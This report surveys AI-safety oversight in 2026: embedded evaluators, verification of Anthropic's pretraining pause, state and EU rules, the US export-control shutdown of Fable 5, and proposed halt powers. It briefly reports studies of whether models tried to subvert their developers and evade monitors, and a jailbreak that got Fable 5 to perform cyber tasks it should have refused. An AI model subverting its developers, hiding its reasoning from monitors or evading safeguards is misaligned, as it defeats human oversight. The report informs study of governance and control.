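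Anthropic has since brought in two embedded evaluators. In September it announced an agreement with the consulting firm Accenture, which will attack models, assess their alignment and test safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the evaluators will be able to watch models in training and speak directly to employees, though the companies were still working out the details. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in the industry's growth.

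In October, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs supported the step but objected, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Global Security Mag). He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. This is a good reason to give a small team a narrow task, such as checking one restart, instead of asking it to vouch for the whole company.

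OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each gets the access its assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes this but considers it less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether models have tried to do so in tests or internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

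Apollo's terms for publishing are fairly strong. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The main restriction is that Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

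None of these arrangements is known to let an evaluator stop a training run. Evaluators can influence a decision mainly by persuading the company or warning the public. They also need the company's cooperation. METR relies on AI companies for access and free use of their models, and a company that dislikes a finding could decline to invite it back. A contract guaranteeing access for several years would make the evaluator less dependent on the company's goodwill.

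### How outsiders could verify a pause

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the company's pretraining delay. Outsiders did not see the original schedule and will not see the new run begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough.

The securities filing partly weakens the objection. Anthropic told investors about the delay on 26 October, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes the company moved something. The filing also came five weeks before Amodei's essay, so Anthropic probably didn't invent the delay for the essay. But the filing is evidence only that the company decided to wait, not that no similar training took place during the delay or that the safeguards will be ready when it ends.

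An evaluator with enough access could check both. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's November study gave code names for three of Anthropic's unreleased internal models and the months in which their training ended, from July to October. Publishing similar dates for a postponed run should not reveal how the company trains its models.

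| What outsiders need to know | Evidence an evaluator could examine | How the company could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The run was due to start | Dated plans and reservations of computing power from before the announcement | By planning an unrealistically early date |
| No covered training took place | Records of every large job, including those on rented computers | By splitting the run into "experiments" |
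| Staff kept to the 14-day wait | Records of which projects used the new model | By labelling capability research as safety research |
| The restart conditions were met | Conditions written beforehand, and the evaluator's own tests | By choosing weak conditions |

Records of computing power are especially useful because pretraining needs so much of it. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips and postpones a run that needs 50 million chip-hours. (These numbers are invented.) Over six weeks, its chips provide about 100 million chip-hours:

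100,000 × 42 days × 24 hours ≈ 100 million

If an evaluator can match 97% of that to permitted work, about 3 million chip-hours remain unexplained, or 6% of what the run needs. The company could not have secretly completed the run with those hours, though it could have tested parts of it. The evaluator would also need to know about every chip the company uses, and cloud providers could help confirm this.

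The evaluator could then publish a short statement giving the planned and actual start dates, any covered training it found, and whether the company met its conditions. It should also be free to say what it could not verify. Anthropic does not plan to begin pretraining before January, so it still has time to give an evaluator the original schedule, the computing records, and a written list of conditions.

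## What governments can require or forbid

An outside evaluator can report that a company restarted training too early, but only a government can order the company to stop. A government might require a published safety policy or a risk assessment, block or withdraw a release, or block training. By early December 2026, the rules on safety policies and risk assessments were the most developed. The European Union also had an explicit power to withdraw a model, and the United States had improvised one. Neither had a clear power to stop a training run.

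### Demanding a published policy

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a frontier safety framework if they train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. The framework must explain how the developer sets capability thresholds, judges whether its safeguards are adequate and protects its model weights. If the developer makes an important change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

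If a company refuses to publish a framework, breaks the one it has published or makes false statements about catastrophic risk, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a developer of this size. Because each company writes its own framework, SB 53 would require the company in the opening example to halt only if it had already promised to. The company could weaken that promise first, as long as it explained why.

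Companies can also have two sets of commitments. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, which thezvi takes as a sign that a developer will, if necessary, write one document to satisfy the law and use another for its real decisions. The developer might then face no penalty for breaking the commitments in the more ambitious document.

New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. An earlier version would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Fines will reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois legislators went further in 2026 with SB 315, which adds outside audits of whether companies follow their own policies, according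 to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Such audits make it harder for a company to hide that it has broken its policy, but they do not strengthen a weak policy.

The federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 was intended to preempt or penalise state rules the administration considers burdensome, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 still applies.

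### Demanding a risk assessment

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. They must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, which matters because the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly happened before release. But the office can't reject an assessment or order a developer to wait.

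The EU's AI Act gives officials more authority. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

A code of practice sets out how companies can comply, and it deals with unproven safeguards more directly than any American law. A company that signs it must decide in advance which risks it will accept, leaving a safety margin. It must then determine that the model's risks are acceptable before proceeding with development, release or use. If they are not, the company must reduce them and assess the model again, or restrict or withdraw it. The company in the opening example would have trouble passing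 this check honestly, since it doesn't know how much of the danger its filters remove.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has two large gaps, because each company writes its own definition of acceptable risk and signing is voluntary. Meta declined to sign in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must still satisfy the AI Act by other means, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

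The US federal government relies on a promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company commits to four layers of control:

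- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

None of these layers requires a developer to halt. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A company that missed the deadline would risk displeasing the administration, a serious concern since June 2026.

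### Blocking or withdrawing a release

The AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also order the developer to add safeguards if the Commission's evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concerns about systemic risk. Before acting, the Commission may open a dialogue in which the developer offers commitments, and it can make those commitments binding. A developer that refuses a measure faces the same fines as one that refuses access, and can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

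This procedure gives the company a chance to answer, but it is poorly suited to an emergency. It also applies only to the European market, so a model withdrawn there could remain available elsewhere.

The United States has no equivalent law. When its government decided in June 2026 that a model had to come off the market, it used export rules.

#### The order to Anthropic

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days to assess a new model before sharing it with trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* reports that an earlier proposal had allowed 90 days. Officials would use classified tests to decide which models were covered. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

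Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

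The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters describe a wider concern in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models. The government did not publish the order or identify a specific threat.

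Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same things, which cyber defenders do routinely. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* calls the jailbreak potentially narrow, meaning that it worked on some requests but not on almost all of them. If that is right, the government treated a flaw in one filter as a failure of the whole safeguard. Officials may have had other evidence, and one told Politico that they had pleaded with Anthropic for hours before turning to export controls. Without a published finding, outsiders could not judge whether the response was proportionate.

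#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has fairly often used such letters to stop chip sales to specific Chinese buyers. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that no earlier letter was as broad as this one, which covered every foreign national in the world.

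The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching a hostile country's military intelligence service.

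Both grounds depend on treating the use of a model over the internet as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that letting customers use cloud software was not an export, as long as they received no underlying technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's authority.

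The decision also had few internal checks. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was required.

#### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

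None of these promises, though sensible, required Fable 5's safeguards to pass a test. The public could not tell whether the filters had improved or officials had decided the danger was smaller than they first thought. Like several of the companies' own halts, this one ended without published evidence that the original problem was gone.

### Licensing without a law

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

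Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, and gives the full argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He writes that no single step created a licence, but the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it could hardly treat a request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion from a different political position.

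Conner is right about the pressure on companies, but there is a reasonable case against the label. The executive order disclaims licensing, and Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress. A developer that refused a request might therefore win in court, but it could lose weeks of sales first, while a competitor that had cooperated stayed on the market.

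The system also lacks the protections a licence gives an applicant. A drug company knows roughly what evidence regulators want and how to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its AI framework in early August but still had not published it when Conner wrote in mid-October, so a developer with unproven safeguards could not use it to find out in advance how much testing would be enough.

OpenAI cooperated but did not want this to become the normal way to release models in the long run, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called this intervention the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the fact.

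The table summarises the existing rules.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What the government can demand | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | A published framework, risk summaries and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose models | Risk assessment, access for testing, new safeguards, restriction or withdrawal | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
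| US export controls | In force; first used against an AI model in June 2026 | A licence before any foreign national uses the model | Fines, and prison for wilful violations |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing by law | No legal penalty |

### Blocking training

None of these rules gives a government a reliable way to stop a training run. Under the EU code, signatories are not supposed to continue development if the risk is unacceptable, but the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A company could therefore argue that the Commission has no authority over a model it has not yet sold. The American export order did not forbid Anthropic to train new models, though it may have slowed research by keeping foreign employees away from two finished ones for at least two weeks.

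Several proposals in Congress would change this, though none had become law by early December. They differ in who could order a halt and what that person would have to find before doing so.

| Proposal | Who could halt | What they could halt | What they would have to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The commerce secretary | A company's AI development | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
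| FRONTIER Act, revised | The federal government, through a new regulator in the Commerce Department | Dangerous models | That the model is dangerous; the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | The same kind of regulator | Release, by withholding approval | Nothing; the company must get approval first |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | The commerce secretary, and a federal testing centre for limits on development | Release, and growth in capabilities or in the resources behind them | That a release seems unacceptably dangerous |
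| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. A company that defied a suspension under the bill could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The non-profit Fathom (2026) supported the bill but wanted the government to be able to require companies to close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Waiting until then is a serious weakness when safeguards are unproven, because untested filters are a reason to worry but do not show that a catastrophe is about to happen.

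The July version of the bill would have replaced state frontier safety laws with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan later revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. A company that could not show its safeguards worked would have to wait, even if nobody had proved that the model was dangerous. But the requirement covers only release, so a company could train a model and use it internally for months before it had to apply.

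The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier in a model's development. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal and public deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing body, could require companies to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

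The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers for the commerce secretary to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill would not apply for 18 months. Anthropic had only just released Claude Opus 4 eighteen months before December 2026, so rules designed for today's models could easily take effect after several more generations have been released.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a way to shut their systems down. This is a modest requirement, but OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, which shows why someone should check that the mechanism works. At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill that would permanently ban developing superintelligence, defined to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. The ban would remain in force even if safeguards improved.

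### What Anthropic has asked for

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft. It called for mandatory outside testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. It also called for a government power to block or reverse the release of a model that failed these tests, and for protection against political favouritism. Amodei had previously favoured laws that required only transparency, because legislators could not yet tell which tests would matter.

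By November, Amodei had extended the proposal to five principles:

1. Developers assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside the companies.
4. Speed limits, such as a wait before a new model helps build its successor, prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Government and industry pace the frontier as a whole.

The plan would let the government block risky training, which his June essay did not propose. thezvi supports the principles but doubts that risk reports and audits would constrain companies. A company determined to game a required report could probably do so, and the law would have to specify who decides whether a report is good enough. The EU code has the same problem, since a company can meet its duty to assess its risks and still set its own standard for accepting them.

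The draft bill that Anthropic privately circulated in October is much weaker than the November principles. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and only over risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state AI laws. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, which states could exceed in most areas, and that obeying it should not shield companies from liability. Anthropic should say whether it still supports the October text.

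### Objections to a power to halt

Some opponents fear regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large developers can afford auditors and lawyers that a start-up can't. Most proposals partly address this by exempting small companies. Anthropic's framework, for example, covers a developer of very large models only if it has more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

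Regulatory capture can also make rules too weak, and the evidence for this is stronger. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) says the October draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Legislators can use companies' knowledge of testing without letting them decide which finding triggers a halt.

Officials may also lack the expertise to use the power well. CAISI tests frontier models but can't restrict them, while the export-control office can restrict them but does little testing. In July the Atlantic Council described CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director. It proposed that the export-control office act only on a written CAISI finding, which would at least give the people who understand the tests a part in the decision. But a company may share less with CAISI if anything it discloses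 could lead to a shutdown. The Atlantic Council therefore proposed thresholds for review that don't depend on what companies volunteer.

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on independent verification organisations instead. Under the July version of FRONTIER, these organisations would compete for business, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work failed in practice. Competition could improve testing methods, but it could also reward lenient verifiers if developers choose their own. Revoking a licence would also come too late to protect anyone who had relied on the bad assessment.

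#### Political misuse

A president with the power to halt a model could use it against a company for reasons unrelated to safety. The June order raised this concern because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military use of its models. That does not prove the order was retaliation, but the secrecy around it made retaliation impossible to rule out. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. The James Madison Institute warns that officials who control a release could demand changes to what a model says.

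The proposed protections would make government action fairer but slower, each in a different way. The Atlantic Council would require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before the government could suspend a widely used model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. Conner wants public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to a judge first.

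A good rule would let officials order a halt of a few days, without a judge's prior approval, if they have reasonable evidence that a dangerous model's safeguards have failed or that nobody has adequately tested them. Waiting for a judge is risky when AI agents may already be attacking other systems, and officials who had to show ongoing harm would act too late to stop a biological weapon. Under this rule, officials would have to publish as much of their evidence as security allows, and they would need a judge's approval to extend the halt. The company could end it sooner by passing a test named in the order. A mistaken order would then last only days, and an official with a grudge would soon have to defend the order in court.

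#### China

RANE warns that limits on American releases could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Such limits can lose American companies business, since customers who lose a service without notice may choose a supplier that Washington can't switch off. Release limits have a much smaller effect on research. A 30-day review takes up about 8 to 17% of a lead of 6 to 12 months, and developers can keep improving a model while officials test it. A power to block training would reduce the lead more, so it needs a stronger justification and a firmer time limit.

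Amodei argues that America's lead over China leaves room for reasonable precautions, and that America can slow China in other ways, such as tighter chip controls. The two governments have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Either could use it to warn the other of a danger it has found, but a warning does not oblige either to halt training or release.

An American order also cannot recall a Chinese model whose weights are already public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the danger from such models, but only if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. A government can therefore be sure of halting a dangerous model only before its weights are published.
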